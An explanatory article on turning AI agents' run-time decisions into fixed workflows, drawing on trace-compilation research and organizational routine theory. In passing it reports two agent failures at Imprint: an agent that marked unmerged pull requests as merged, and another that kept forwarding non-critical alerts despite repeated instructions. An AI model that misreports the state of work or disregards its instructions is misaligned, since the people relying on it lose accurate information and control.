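# When to turn an AI agent's flexible behavior into a fixed procedure

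## What it means to freeze an agent's behavior

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in a loop. The model picks an action, such as looking up a calendar or changing a record, and the program carries it out. The model then uses the result to pick the next action, until it determines that the task is done. This lets the agent handle requests that nobody programmed it for. But the agent works out its steps again on every run, even for jobs it has done many times, so the same job may go differently on different days, and the model's reasoning costs money each time. The alternative is to set some or all of the steps in advance and have ordinary software repeat them.

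Will Larson, who builds internal agents at the credit-card company Imprint, described a small case of this in *Building an internal agent*. Imprint's engineers post pull requests (proposed code changes that need a colleague's review) in a Slack channel. People often merged a change without marking the message, so anyone looking for requests to review had to guess which were still open. Larson gave an agent a prompt with four steps: read the last ten messages, extract the GitHub link from any message with exactly one, check that pull request's status, and add a ":merged:" emoji if someone had merged or closed it. This mostly worked, but the agent sometimes marked changes that nobody had merged, and then nobody looked at them, which was worse than having no marks. Larson changed a setting so that a Python script did the job instead of the model.

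The script follows the same procedure that the prompt had already spelled out, but code carries it out instead of the model. A model that reads "add the emoji if the request is merged" has to judge whether the condition holds for each message. The script checks the condition with an if-statement, which an engineer wrote once and a colleague reviewed.

The usual terms come from Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents*, which distinguishes workflows, where models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, where the model directs its own process. An *adaptive agent* is an AI system in which a model chooses the next action at run time, based on what has happened so far. A *fixed workflow* is a procedure whose steps and branches someone has set before it runs. It may still call a model at a fixed point, which is known as a *residual model call*. *Freezing* means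 replacing decisions that an agent makes at run time with decisions made in advance and written into a fixed workflow.

Much of the evidence about freezing starts from *traces*. A trace is the record of one agent run's actions, their arguments and, if the system logged them, their results. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) writes it as a tuple (c, u, e₁…eₙ, y, z) of the system context, the user's request, the events in order, the final output and some metadata. The paper allows for logs with arguments but no results, which it describes as common in practice. An engineer reading such a log can see that the agent changed alarm number 7, but has to infer where the 7 came from.

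### Degrees of freezing

Each of an agent's decisions can be frozen separately, so its behavior can be frozen to different degrees. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework describes a range from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything", with developers choosing whether a model, code or a person decides each step. The request "move my wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the rest" can illustrate the main points in that range. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) used it in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, running it in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps. They varied the alarm (wake-up or go-to-sleep), the direction (earlier or later) and the amount (from 20 minutes to two hours).

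A free agent logs in, lists the alarms, works out which one the user means, computes the new time, sets it, disables the others and reports back. It may first read the alarm app's documentation to find out which operations exist. The model chooses all of these steps. In the tests, the agent made 7.7 model calls on average, and a typical run lasted 38 seconds.

The mildest intervention is written advice. Anthropic's version is the skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares to an onboarding guide for a new hire. A skill for the alarm request might tell the agent to list the alarms first, match on the label, and disable everything else at the end. At startup the agent sees only the skill's name and description, and it opens the rest if it judges the skill relevant. It also decides whether to run the bundled scripts. Anthropic's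 guide for skill authors describes different degrees of freedom, from general text for open-ended work such as code review to "Run exactly this script" for fragile work such as a database migration. Strictly speaking, none of this advice freezes the agent's behavior, because a model still has to read even the strictest instruction and act on it.

Written instructions can still make an agent much more consistent. In *FlashScript*, Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026) repeated 120 data-analysis tasks with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The plain agent made the same tool calls as on its first run 72% of the time, an agent with a written skill did so 97% of the time, and a program compiled from an earlier run did so every time. A stronger model might close the remaining gap on tasks like these. However, in *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*, Larson describes an agent using GPT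 5.4, a stronger model though no longer a current one, that was supposed to pass on only critical security alerts. It kept including lesser ones despite repeated rewrites of the prompt and numerous lines beginning "CRITICAL: you must".

Larson's remedy there was the next degree, in which the steps are fixed but some still call a model. Code now filters the alerts by severity, one agent works out which team owns each problem, and another formats the message. For the alarm request, García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiler (a program that produces a fixed workflow from traces) produced a tighter version with 16 steps. Fourteen are plain code, and two call a model, one to identify which type of alarm the user means and the other to determine whether it moves earlier or later. Each call has a closed list of answers, and the run fails if the model returns anything else. A typical run took 0.6 seconds.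 In *Progressive Crystallization*, an account of network operations at Microsoft, Malik (2026) describes the model in such a hybrid as handling "understanding" and not "what to do".

The most completely frozen behavior is code with no model in it. For the alarm request, this would be a script that searches the sentence for "wake-up", "earlier" and a number. It takes almost no compute to run, but it fails when the user writes "the alarm that gets me up for work". Code alone works better for some other requests. García-Carrasco and colleagues also compiled "remove all songs released before 2021" and its variants. Code could extract both the year and the comparison directly from those sentences, so the finished workflow never called a model.

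| Decision in the alarm request | Free agent | Agent with written advice | Fixed steps, residual model calls | Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which operations to use, in which order | Model | Model, with guidance | Set in advance | Set in advance |
| Which alarm the user means | Model | Model, with guidance | Model, from a closed list | Text-matching rule |
| Earlier or later | Model | Model, with guidance | Model, from two options | Text-matching rule |
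| The new time | Model | Model, with guidance | Arithmetic in code | Arithmetic in code |
| Which alarms to disable | Model | Model, with guidance | Set in advance: all others | Set in advance: all others |
| When the job is finished | Model | Model, with guidance | Set in advance | Set in advance |

*LLM-as-Code* (2026), a paper on building agents this way, describes a hardcoded program as running what its author wrote "and nothing else", and a model-run agent as one that "can do anything but guarantees nothing". The middle degree offers some flexibility and some guarantees. According to Sabouri and colleagues, runs still vary after compiling, but only in known places, where people can test the variation separately.

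### Fine-tuning, caching and permissions

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the job, can also make an agent cheaper or safer, but it does not freeze the agent's behavior. As Malik points out, the result is another probabilistic model. A model fine-tuned on a thousand alarm requests may handle the next one faster and more reliably, but it still chooses each action at run time, so there is no procedure to read beforehand.

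Caching an answer means storing an output and returning it when the same question is asked again. For the alarm request, the stored output might be 6:20, which is right only while the alarm is set for 7:00. A fixed workflow stores the subtraction instead, so it still works if the alarm changes. Model providers also cache the text that an agent rereads on every turn, which made up 88% of the agent's input in tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues. This lowers the cost, but the agent still makes every decision.

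A cached value can still be part of a fixed workflow. In an example from Sabouri and colleagues, an analyst asks for an update of the "LA" rental listings. The program looks up "LA" in a stored table of spreadsheet names and calls a model only if the entry is missing. The lookup is a *guard*, a run-time check that must pass before the program uses a fixed step. Here it freezes one decision for the inputs that the program already covers.

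Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the actions it can take but leaves it free to choose among the rest. An agent that cannot delete alarms can still disable the wrong one. Freezing does not remove any permissions or capabilities. Larson notes that Imprint's scripts have "the same permission and capabilities" as the model they replace, and that any later edit to a script could also bring in new software. A team that worries about what an agent *could* do needs access controls, whether or not it freezes anything.

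### A fixed sequence around one decisive call

A program can meet the definition of a fixed workflow even if everything depends on one step that is a model call. García-Carrasco and colleagues built something close to this as a comparison. Their program put all the recorded traces for a type of request into a single prompt, added the new request, had a model write Python code, and ran the result. These steps were the same every time, and each run made one model call, which was also the average for their compiled workflows. The program solved all 30 test cases, but the model wrote the whole procedure anew for each one, at about three times the cost of the ordinary agent.

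Counting model calls therefore does not show how much of a task is frozen, and neither does a diagram of the steps if one box reads "run the generated code". *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026), an article from the software company LangChain, separates three questions: who decides the output of each step, who decides which step comes next, and who decides what steps are available. In the code-writing program, the outer order is fixed, but the one model step outputs a list of further steps, so the model decides all three. It is reasonable to conclude that only the wrapper is frozen, because the actions on the alarms are part of the procedure wherever they are written down, and a model chooses them at run time.

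García-Carrasco and colleagues guard against this in their workflow format with a rule that "free text never chooses the next node". The rule helps, but it would not catch an operation that executed generated text, so a reviewer also has to check what the code does with each answer.

A milder version of the problem remains even when the model has to choose from a closed list. In the compiled alarm workflow, the model picks between "wake-up" and "go-to-sleep". If it picks wrongly, the code will shift the bedtime alarm and switch off the one meant to wake the user. The workflow still counts as fixed because the possible actions and their order are known beforehand, but its outcome depends on the model's choice. The scale of agency in Hugging Face's *What are agents?* also leaves out the consequences of a choice. It grades control over the program's flow, so it places a model that only switches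 between two code paths near the bottom, even though that choice can have serious consequences. A useful description of a frozen task has to name the remaining model calls and what depends on each one.

### The argument for freezing

The case for freezing a task, put as a chain, has five premises.

1. The task recurs often enough. This is false if it comes up fewer times than the *break-even count*, the number of runs after which a workflow has repaid what it cost to build.
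2. Its variation has a pattern, and the evidence covers that pattern. This is false if cases keep arriving that differ in ways no trace or task description showed.
3. People can check the procedure before it runs. This is false if nobody can say what a correct result would be, or if the available checks test only the workflow's form.
4. A checked procedure is easier to predict and oversee than the agent it replaces. This is false if the residual model calls decide the outcome, or if people stop watching a workflow once they have approved it.
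5. What the task loses in flexibility is small or recoverable. This is false if the workflow can take an irreversible action in a case it does not fit before anyone notices.

Therefore, freeze.

The conclusion need not apply to a whole task, because the premises may hold for only some of its decisions. In the alarm request, they easily hold for the order of the steps. But the second premise may well fail for the ways users refer to an alarm, which is a reason to let a model work out which alarm they mean.

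Larson's experience fits the argument. In *Building internal agents* (2026), Larson reports that scripted workflows "have always worked well" at Imprint because the team understands the problem by the time it writes one. The team had no good method for the jobs it did not yet understand. The successes therefore come from tasks that had already met the second premise, and they offer little guidance on how to tell beforehand whether a new task does.

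## How organizations turn practice into written procedure

Imprint's scripts worked because its engineers already understood each job when they wrote the script for it. Other organizations take the same step when they write a manual for how people do a job, and researchers have studied for decades what such manuals capture and what drawbacks they have. The basic unit of this research is the *routine*, a repeated pattern of interdependent actions that an organization uses to do a piece of work. For instance, when a customer's order comes in, one person checks it, another packs the goods and a third sends the invoice, each responding to what the others have done. *Codification* means writing down how to do a task, in a manual, checklist, tool or program.

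An organization's written procedures can omit routines that people follow and include routines that nobody follows. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organizations as "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". People can keep following a routine after they forget the history behind it. For example, a clerk may phone every customer before shipping a large order because one once went to the wrong address, even if everyone who remembers the mistake has left. Someone who documents the clerk's work will record the phone call, but can record the reason only if somebody still knows it.

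### Routines as memory and as truce

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Nelson and Winter (1982) argued that organizations retain their knowledge of how to operate mostly by using it, or "remember by doing". Firms keep files too, but daily use preserves a routine at little extra cost, often less than the cost of keeping written records. However, it preserves only what the firm currently does. In their example, a factory in steady operation doesn't need its lathe operator to remember how to make parts for a product it dropped three years earlier, so that knowledge tends to fade.

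Nelson and Winter compare routines to individual skills. A skilled person runs through a sequence of steps, makes many small choices without noticing them, and cannot fully explain the performance afterwards. In an example they take from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, swimmers stay afloat by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, and most of them do not know it. Such knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people can use it but find it hard to put into words. A how-to book therefore gives a learner a starting point at best. Someone could spend a few minutes memorizing a paragraph on how to land an airplane and still be unable to land one.

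But a skill can be more or less tacit. Nelson and Winter point out that people on the ground have sometimes used a radio to talk an untrained person through landing a small plane. So how much of a skill people put into words depends partly on how much effort the circumstances justify.

Knowing a job also includes knowing when to do each part. Workers take their cues from gauges, clocks, incoming mail and each other. On an assembly line, the arrival of a half-finished product makes the next operation possible and signals that it is due. A manual that describes every operation correctly but omits these cues leaves out part of the routine.

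Nelson and Winter also describe a routine as a truce. People in a firm have different interests, and a settled way of working lets them work together without reopening every disagreement. Lorenz notes in *Organisational Routines In the Light of 'Old' Evolutionary Economics* that they gave this idea only five pages, and that later researchers paid more attention to knowledge than to conflict. Zbaracki and Bergen (2010) supplied some of the missing evidence in *When Truces Collapse*, a study of how one manufacturing firm changed its prices. The routine worked for small changes even though sales and marketing each kept their own interpretation of the market. Large changes brought their conflict over information and interests into the open.

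A written procedure could upset such an arrangement, because it may have to specify whose view of the market determines the price. Lorenz, drawing on the economist John R. Commons, explains that local practices often stay vague because people have little reason to spell out who has the right to decide what until a dispute arises. In Commons's account, practices become precise when someone in authority settles a dispute and so sets a precedent. An attempt to write a procedure can probably start such a dispute as well as end one. If so, the work of codifying a practice includes bargaining over who decides.

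### The idea, the performances and the document

Feldman and Pentland, in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), distinguish two aspects of a routine. The *ostensive* aspect is its general idea or structure, and the *performative* aspect is what specific people do at specific times and places. People use the general idea to guide their actions and to explain how their office handles something, and their actions maintain or change the idea. If a colleague handles an unusual order in a new way and others copy it, the routine has changed without anyone redesigning it. Feldman and Pentland therefore treat routines as a source of change as well as stability, whereas earlier researchers had mostly associated them with inertia.

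In Larson's emoji case, the idea was to mark every merged pull request, but in practice people often forgot. A written rule telling them to do it would have been an artifact, separate from both the idea and the practice, and might have had little effect on what they did.

Pentland and Feldman (2008), in *Designing routines*, warn against "the folly of designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action", using a failed software implementation as their example. They argue that routines are generative systems, in which people produce the recognizable pattern anew each time and an artifact such as a form or program is only one influence on what they do. A manager who introduces new software therefore still has to find out what people will do with it.

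In *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr describes Xerox photocopier technicians he followed in the 1980s, who needed much more than their detailed manual. Xerox gave them diagnostic procedures in the form of decision trees, where the result of each test determined whether to run another or replace a part. A technician could follow these steps without understanding the copier, which was enough for faults that the designers had foreseen. For other faults, the technicians pieced together the machine's history, asked customers how they had been using it, and told each other stories about earlier failures. In one case, a copier's error codes were misleading, and the prescribed repair did not help. The technician and a specialist swapped stories about similar machines until they found an explanation that fit the symptoms.

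The technicians' stories contained knowledge that the manual's decision tree lacked, about which symptoms tend to occur together and what causes them. A technician with that knowledge can devise a test that isn't in any manual. Orr's close study of one group cannot establish how often the manual was enough, and a manual that covers most repairs may be worth having. But it probably looked more complete than it was, because the technicians made up for what was missing. A company that judged the manual by the number of repaired copiers would have been measuring the technicians' knowledge as well.

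### Three ways of learning and their costs

If much of a routine is never written down, a firm needs to know when writing is worth the effort. Zollo and Winter's 1999 working paper, *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, compares three ways in which firms learn to improve their routines. It focuses on *dynamic capability*, their term for a learned and systematic way of creating and changing operating routines. For example, a firm with a dynamic capability has a process for improving how it handles acquisitions in general, not just a single acquisition that it handled well.

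The easiest way for an organization to learn is by accumulating experience. People do the work, notice poor results and adjust. This requires staff who stay long enough to remember what happened, good monitoring of results, and incentives to look for improvements. But repetition makes work automatic, so people may gradually forget why each step is there.

Discussion, which Zollo and Winter call *articulation*, takes more time. After a project, the team meets to compare experiences and argue about what worked, using time its members could have spent on other projects. Busy teams have the most experience to discuss, but they also give up the most work by stopping to discuss it.

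Codification takes the most time and managerial attention, because people usually have to discuss the practice, then produce a document or tool and keep it up to date. A formal procedure also makes the organization slower to change.

Writing a procedure forces a team to decide what caused its results. Suppose a team remembers that it called a new partner's engineers early and that the alliance went well. The team can tell that story without knowing whether the call helped, but to write a manual it has to decide whether it did, and if so, whether managers should always call early or only when the partner's technology is unfamiliar. Zollo and Winter compare this to drafting a research paper, which exposes hidden assumptions and gaps in an argument. Firms usually write manuals to spread a practice, but Zollo and Winter think that what the writers learn can be at least as valuable as the manual.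 The writers may still settle on the wrong cause, in which case the manual will spread their mistake.

Zollo and Winter illustrate the choice of whether to codify practice with two companies known for managing strategic alliances well. Hewlett-Packard built a database of its past alliances and required a written post-mortem on each. It distilled the lessons into a 400-page binder of criteria and pitfalls for every phase of an alliance, and ran workshops open to any of its managers. Corning deliberately avoided codifying its practices and relied on experience and apprenticeship. Both approaches appeared successful, though Corning's was more vulnerable to experienced people leaving. The comparison shows that a firm can do well without a binder, but not whether Hewlett-Packard's was worth producing.

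### Varied tasks and unclear causes

Zollo and Winter propose that the best way to learn a task depends on its features, including its *heterogeneity*, or how much it differs from one occasion to the next. A company that has bought firms in many industries cannot easily tell which lessons from the last purchase apply to the next, and its experts may generalize wrongly. Zollo and Winter hypothesize that discussion and codification gain an advantage over plain experience as heterogeneity increases, because people then have to work out how the differences between cases affect the results.

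Another hypothesis concerns *causal ambiguity*, or how unclear the links are between actions and outcomes. Ambiguity grows when a task has many parts that depend on each other, especially if people carry them out at the same time. After a merger that combined payroll, branches and computer systems at once, it is hard to tell which decision drove customers away. Zollo and Winter again expect deliberate analysis to gain an advantage over experience as ambiguity grows, and they make a similar prediction for rare tasks. They note in the published version, *Deliberate Learning and the Evolution of Dynamic Capabilities* (2002), that the prediction for rare tasks runs against common practice. A bank will typically write detailed instructions for opening an account but not for acquiring another bank.

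The early evidence that Zollo and Winter collected supports these hypotheses only indirectly. Singh and Zollo found that US banks that put more effort into codifying how they integrated acquisitions improved their return on assets relative to competitors, while past acquisition experience had no significant effect. Walston studied re-engineering at about 1,000 US hospitals and found that codified guidelines and coordination tools influenced how far a hospital could cut costs, but having re-engineered before did not. Kale found that discussion and codification mattered about equally for firms forming joint ventures.

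The studies suggest that codification can help with tasks like these, but the tasks were relatively rare, varied and ambiguous all at once, so the studies don't isolate the effect of variety. Testing the heterogeneity hypothesis would require checking whether codification's advantage grows as tasks become more varied while other things stay similar. Zollo and Leshchinskii found that codification improved the performance of acquisitions up to a point, beyond which more codification was associated with worse results. Zollo and Winter suggest that coordination and opportunity costs eventually outweigh the gains from further analysis.

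A later study of German multinationals, *The Merits of Playing It by the Book*, measured formalization (the use of rules and procedures) separately from routinization (how repetitive and unvarying the work is). Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, more formalized firms tended to have stronger dynamic capabilities, meaning the ability to change. Firms with more routinized work tended to have weaker ones. This fits the view that a firm can write down its procedures without becoming rigid. But the study looked at general features of firms, so it does not establish whether written procedures help more with varied or ambiguous tasks.

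Even if the hypotheses are right, they do not justify freezing varied tasks. They concern how firms learn to improve their routines, and much of the expected benefit comes from the thinking that goes into writing a document. Hewlett-Packard's managers could read the binder and then depart from it when a new alliance differed from earlier ones. A fixed workflow allows such discretion only in the steps that still call a model. Someone deciding whether to freeze a varied task might therefore benefit from writing a procedure for it, discover how much the cases differ, and decide to leave the agent in charge.

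An engineer who turns an agent's behavior into a script has to ask what each step is for. If a compiler generates the script from traces and a person only approves it, that question may go unanswered. The organization then has the script but has missed much of what Zollo and Winter regard as the benefit of writing it.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Researchers have begun to apply organization theory to AI agents. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like organizations, they divide work, coordinate its parts and repeat recognizable patterns. But prompts, memory, tools and permissions sustain these patterns, whereas human organizations also depend on trust, professional identity and moral responsibility, so each argument about routines has to be checked separately before anyone applies it to agents.

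The argument about memory changes most when applied to agents. Agents do not quit, so they do not pose the risk that Corning took by relying on experienced staff. However, running a task does not change the underlying model, so an ordinary agent starts its thousandth run with no more knowledge than its first unless someone saves notes or traces and gives them to it. An organization that relies on such an agent therefore has to record any knowledge it wants to keep, including what human staff would remember from doing the work. Replacing the model can also resemble losing a whole staff at once, because the new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

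A written procedure can disturb a truce among the people who work with AI agents, even though the agents themselves, as Liu notes, do not defend their status or form informal coalitions. If an agent recommends prices case by case, sales and marketing may each accept its recommendations for their own reasons. A fixed workflow needs an explicit pricing rule, and the main obstacle to writing one may be that the two groups cannot agree on it, rather than any limit on what the agent can do.

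Pentland and Feldman's warning about the gap between a manual and what people do also applies differently here. The gap largely disappears inside a compiled program, which carries out its own steps. It remains, though often much smaller, for written skills, because an agent has to interpret them. It also remains for the people who supply a workflow's inputs and act on its outputs. They can ignore the workflow, work around it or use it for cases it was never meant to handle.

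A structure that works for people may not work for agents. Liu compared several structures in a simulation of 8,000 tasks, and a committee of debating agents did much worse than a single agent. The simulation builds in assumptions about the overhead of passing information between agents, so Liu's runs with real models are more informative about the structures themselves. With small commercial models, a single agent scored 92 for quality and succeeded in all 12 runs. A pipeline modeled on a standard operating procedure, with separate stages for planning, solving, review and synthesis, scored 89 and succeeded in 10. With weaker open models, the pipeline scored higher for quality, 76 to 69, over eight runs each.

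These samples are too small to settle which structure is better, and the models are well behind today's best. The pipeline also used a model at every stage, so the experiment did not test what happens when code makes a decision instead of a model. It does illustrate a drawback of fixing the order of work while leaving its content to models. Each stage depends on the previous stage's summary, so an early error can pass through all the later stages.

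Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, are more optimistic about borrowing from organizations. They compare assigning medical agents to specialties, as a hospital does with its doctors, with giving each agent a few tasks in a standard workflow. The workflow makes it easier to find errors and enforce rules because decisions follow a predictable path, while the specialist design makes it easier to choose suitable experts for each case. This is close to the choice between fixed and adaptive behavior. But they describe their proposals as preliminary, and caution that standard theories of organization design do not account for agents that may not keep to their assigned roles consistently over long exchanges.

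Traces give researchers who study agents an advantage over those who study organizations. Pentland (2016) recalls that field notes from studies with Feldman contained only fragments of routines. An observer can be in only one place at a time, and a routine may span several offices and weeks. An agent's trace can cover the whole run, and engineers can compare hundreds of traces.

Even a complete log needs interpretation. In *Analyzing Organizational Routines in Online Knowledge Collaborations*, Keegan, Lev and Arazy (2015) looked for routines in 37,515 revisions to 96 Wikipedia articles. They arranged the logs into sequences by editor, article and type of edit, and searched for patterns that recurred more often than chance would explain. They could identify common sequences statistically, but they still had to work out what behavior each one represented. An editor who makes ten small changes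 in a row, for example, might be polishing the text or saving work in progress.

Asking an agent for its reasons, or logging the reasoning it writes as it works, can help fill this gap, but the explanation may omit something that influenced the choice. Nelson and Winter's swimmer could likewise give a sincere account of staying afloat without mentioning the air in their lungs. They also remark that a complex machine may embody something like tacit knowledge, in that it "gets the job done, but nobody can explain how". They were writing about factory equipment, but the description fits a language model at least as well.

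The missing reasons matter when someone decides which steps to keep. Suppose that in every trace of the alarm request, the agent reads the app's documentation before it starts and lists the alarms a second time before disabling the others. Both steps look removable. A fixed workflow can probably skip the documentation, because its author already knows which operations exist. The second listing might also be unnecessary, or it might catch an alarm that the user added since the first listing. If nobody changed the alarms during the recorded runs, the traces will look the same in either case.

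## How recorded runs become a fixed workflow

The alarm agent's second listing shows the main difficulty in compiling. A trace records what an agent did, and the compiler has to work out how much of it the task required. El Yadouni and Li's TraceCompiler first groups traces of the same task, removes calls that contributed nothing to the result, and finds which calls needed the output of earlier ones. It then sorts the values in each call into constants, inputs and values that a model still has to choose, and writes the workflow. TraceCompiler is a written skill that a language model follows, so a model still makes many of the decisions, but it makes them once, before the workflow runs, and leaves a record that people can check.

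### Grouping and cleaning the traces

A single recorded run mixes the requirements of a task with the habits of one agent, so TraceCompiler compares several. It converts each run into a list of numbers that reflects the user's request and the tool calls that followed, then groups runs with similar numbers. It sets the similarity threshold to favor groups that are too small, because splitting one task across two groups still produces two working workflows, while merging two tasks produces one workflow that mixes them up. TraceCompiler compiles only groups of at least three runs.

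Grouping is the stage with the weakest evidence. In a test on 720 dialogues about travel, 42 of the 50 groups each came from a single travel domain, but about half of the dialogues fit no usable group. El Yadouni and Li no longer have the version of the data behind this result, and when they reran their released code, it produced about 12 groups that were much more mixed. A team that already knows which task it wants to turn into a fixed workflow can avoid the problem by selecting the traces itself.

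The next stage removes wasted steps, such as reading documentation, retrying failed calls and looking up facts the agent never uses. Across 56 recurring tasks in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps from the alarm example, documentation lookups and exact repeats made up 51% of the calls in the median task.

Some repeated calls are necessary, though, and counting calls doesn't distinguish them from wasted ones. TraceCompiler compares the calls' arguments instead. An agent that searches for seven songs makes seven calls with different titles, and the workflow needs all of them. If the agent corrects a call until it succeeds, the workflow needs only the last version. If only the page number changes, from 0 to 1 to 2, the agent is reading through pages of results, which a workflow can do with a loop.

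An exact repeat can be a deliberate check, like the second alarm listing. The 51% figure counts exact repeats as removable even if the agent changed something between the calls, so it includes some of these checks. It also leaves out other waste, such as retries with slightly different arguments.

Traces of the same task can also differ in length. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. In one run, an agent opens two drawers, visits a desk and a bed, and takes a book. In another, it visits two shelves and opens two drawers before it takes a mug. No fixed list of steps fits both runs, but a loop does: go to the next place, open it if possible, look for the object, and take it once it is found. SKILL-DISCO looks for patterns that several successful traces share, because a pattern in only one trace may be a coincidence.

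### Which step needs which result

A trace records calls in order, but only some of that order matters. Suppose an agent lists the alarms, checks the calendar and then changes alarm 7. The change depends on the list, because the agent found the number 7 there. It may not depend on the calendar check, even though that came immediately before it.

TraceCompiler therefore makes call B wait for call A only if one of B's arguments contains a value that must have come from A's output. The order of the calls alone is not enough. The compiler has to rule out the user's request, the system's standing instructions, default settings and the output of every other earlier call as sources of the value. If the user had typed "alarm 7", the number would not be evidence that the agent needed the list.

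The compiler searches all earlier calls, not just the previous one, for the source of a value. In one trace, an agent used a password it had read nine calls earlier, with a documentation lookup in between. For every dependency it accepts, the compiler records the value, the proposed source and the alternatives it excluded, so a reviewer can check the reasoning. If another source remains plausible, the compiler marks the dependency as suspected and does not use it to constrain the order of the workflow.

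El Yadouni and Li tested the principle on T1, a set of travel dialogues with reference plans written as code. The plans show which steps use which results. Running the full compiler on all 3,350 dialogues would have cost too much, so they wrote a simplified version of the rule that runs without a model. They compared this version with methods that use only the order of the steps. In the results below, precision is the share of reported dependencies that are real, and recall is the share of the 15,775 real dependencies that a method finds.

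| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each call depends on the one just before it (adjacency) | 0.584 | 0.908 |
| As above, but only for pairs that recur across traces | 0.617 | 0.842 |
| Each call depends on every earlier call | 0.231 | 0.998 |
| Simplified argument rule | 0.928 | 0.943 |

About 42% of the dependencies inferred from adjacent calls were false. Requiring a pair of calls to recur helped only slightly, probably because an agent that habitually makes two unrelated calls in the same order produces the same false dependency each time.

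This is good evidence that order is not enough, but it is less informative about TraceCompiler's own rule. The simplified version used information about which calls shared a value, which the order-based methods lacked, so it only had to identify which earlier call had produced that value. It ruled out calls that had used the value as an input, which left 8.2 candidates on average, and then chose the most recent. When El Yadouni and Li made it choose at random among the same candidates, precision fell to 0.403, so most of its accuracy came from choosing the most recent call, which depends on order.

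The full compiler does attempt the complete exclusion test. It reached a precision and recall of 0.992 on 250 dependencies, but this was a single run, nobody recorded the model's version, and the individual predictions are not public. In AppWorld, the simplified rule recovered 546 of 563 dependencies on login tokens (temporary codes that an app issues when a user logs in). These tokens are hidden in the logs, so El Yadouni and Li reconstructed them using an assumption similar to the rule's. They therefore present the result only as a consistency check.

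A rule that infers the order of calls from the values they return could also miss an order that matters for another reason. In AppWorld, an agent has to finish the work and then report that the task is complete. The report might not contain any value that the earlier calls returned, but a workflow that sent it first would still be wrong.

The logs may also fail to show that a result can expire. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) describes a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. The confirmation is valid only while the price is current, but the trace shows only the three steps in order. Zhao's system labels each dependency as observed in the trace, declared by extra logging or inferred from an assumption. Even an observed dependency shows only that two steps used the same resource, not that one relied on the other. Someone who knows about prices would have to add a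 guard that rechecks the price before the agent confirms the reservation.

### Constants, inputs and open choices

After finding which calls depend on each other, the compiler must determine where the workflow will get each value. TraceCompiler distinguishes constants, values from the user's request, copies of earlier results, values that code can compute from other values, and values that need a model. In the alarm request, the user's account name is a constant, the 40 minutes come from the request, the alarm's number is copied from the list, and code can compute the new time. A model may still be needed to identify which alarm the user means.

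Some values that look constant in a trace change later. The token that an app returns at login soon expires, unlike a user's password, which may stay the same for years. A workflow that stored the token from a trace would stop working when it expired. TraceCompiler therefore treats the token as a copy of the login call's result, which the workflow has to obtain again for each session.

A compiler that has only one trace must guess which values will vary. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) compiles one successful run on a phone, computer or website into a program that repeats the taps and typing, and checks the screen before each action. It turned a run that added a contact called Emilia Gonzalez into a program that takes the first name, last name and phone number as parameters, so it can add other people too. But the program always selects "Mobile" as the type of phone number, and one run doesn't show whether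 the user prefers that for every contact or it was just right for Emilia Gonzalez. A description of the task can help. Sabouri and colleagues found that programs a model wrote from one run alone failed on other instances of the task, while programs it wrote from the run and the request template did not.

### A payment request and a playlist

El Yadouni and Li applied the full method to two tasks in AppWorld, with three traces of each. In one task, the agent requests money through the payment app Venmo. The three runs made 34 calls in total, about half of them documentation lookups. One run had to correct a failed login, and one read three pages of the user's friends list. If the user is already logged in, the compiled workflow needs 11 calls for the same three runs, five for the one with the friends list and three for each of the others.

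In two runs, the agent found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends, and in the other it used the phone's contacts. Nothing in the traces showed when to use which, so the compiler left this choice to a model at run time. A fixed rule to try Venmo first and then the phone can easily find the wrong person, because it searches two address books for a bare first name. That is a serious mistake when the next step asks that person for money.

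El Yadouni and Li tested the workflow on unseen cases by holding out each of the three runs in turn and allowing the workflow to use only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared in the other two. For each run, AppWorld then ran seven tests on the final state of the apps. The workflow passed all seven tests for two of the runs and one of seven for the third, for a total of 15 out of 21.

The third was the run that had used the phone's contacts. With it held out, the two remaining traces showed only the Venmo friends list, and the recipient was not on it. The workflow stopped without requesting money from anyone, which was a failure but much better than sending the request to someone else with a similar name. In real use, such a case would need a *fallback*, which hands the task to an adaptive agent or a person when the fixed workflow does not fit.

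The score of 15 out of 21 reflects manual work as well as the compiler's output. TraceCompiler has no software for running its workflows, so El Yadouni and Li translated this one into AppWorld calls by hand. They also replaced the model call that the compiler had left in the workflow with their own rules for extracting details from the user's sentence. These rules suit this task's phrasing, and on other requests they extract wrong values without reporting an error. The test also assumed that the request had already reached the right workflow. The result therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that the steps and dependencies recovered from two runs can work on a third if the two runs include the path it needs.

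In the other task, the agent took songs from a list in the to-do app Todoist, searched for each one on Spotify and updated a playlist. It made 106 calls across the three runs. Cleaning reduced these to 59, or to 45 under a stricter rule for repeats. But no recorded call showed whether the agent had added the songs to the playlist or removed them, and in every run it had read the documentation for both operations.

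TraceCompiler did not produce a workflow because its instructions forbid one if a step has an irreversible effect and the traces do not determine what that effect should be. The instructions also forbid leaving the choice to a model at run time, on the grounds that that model would have less evidence than the compiler.

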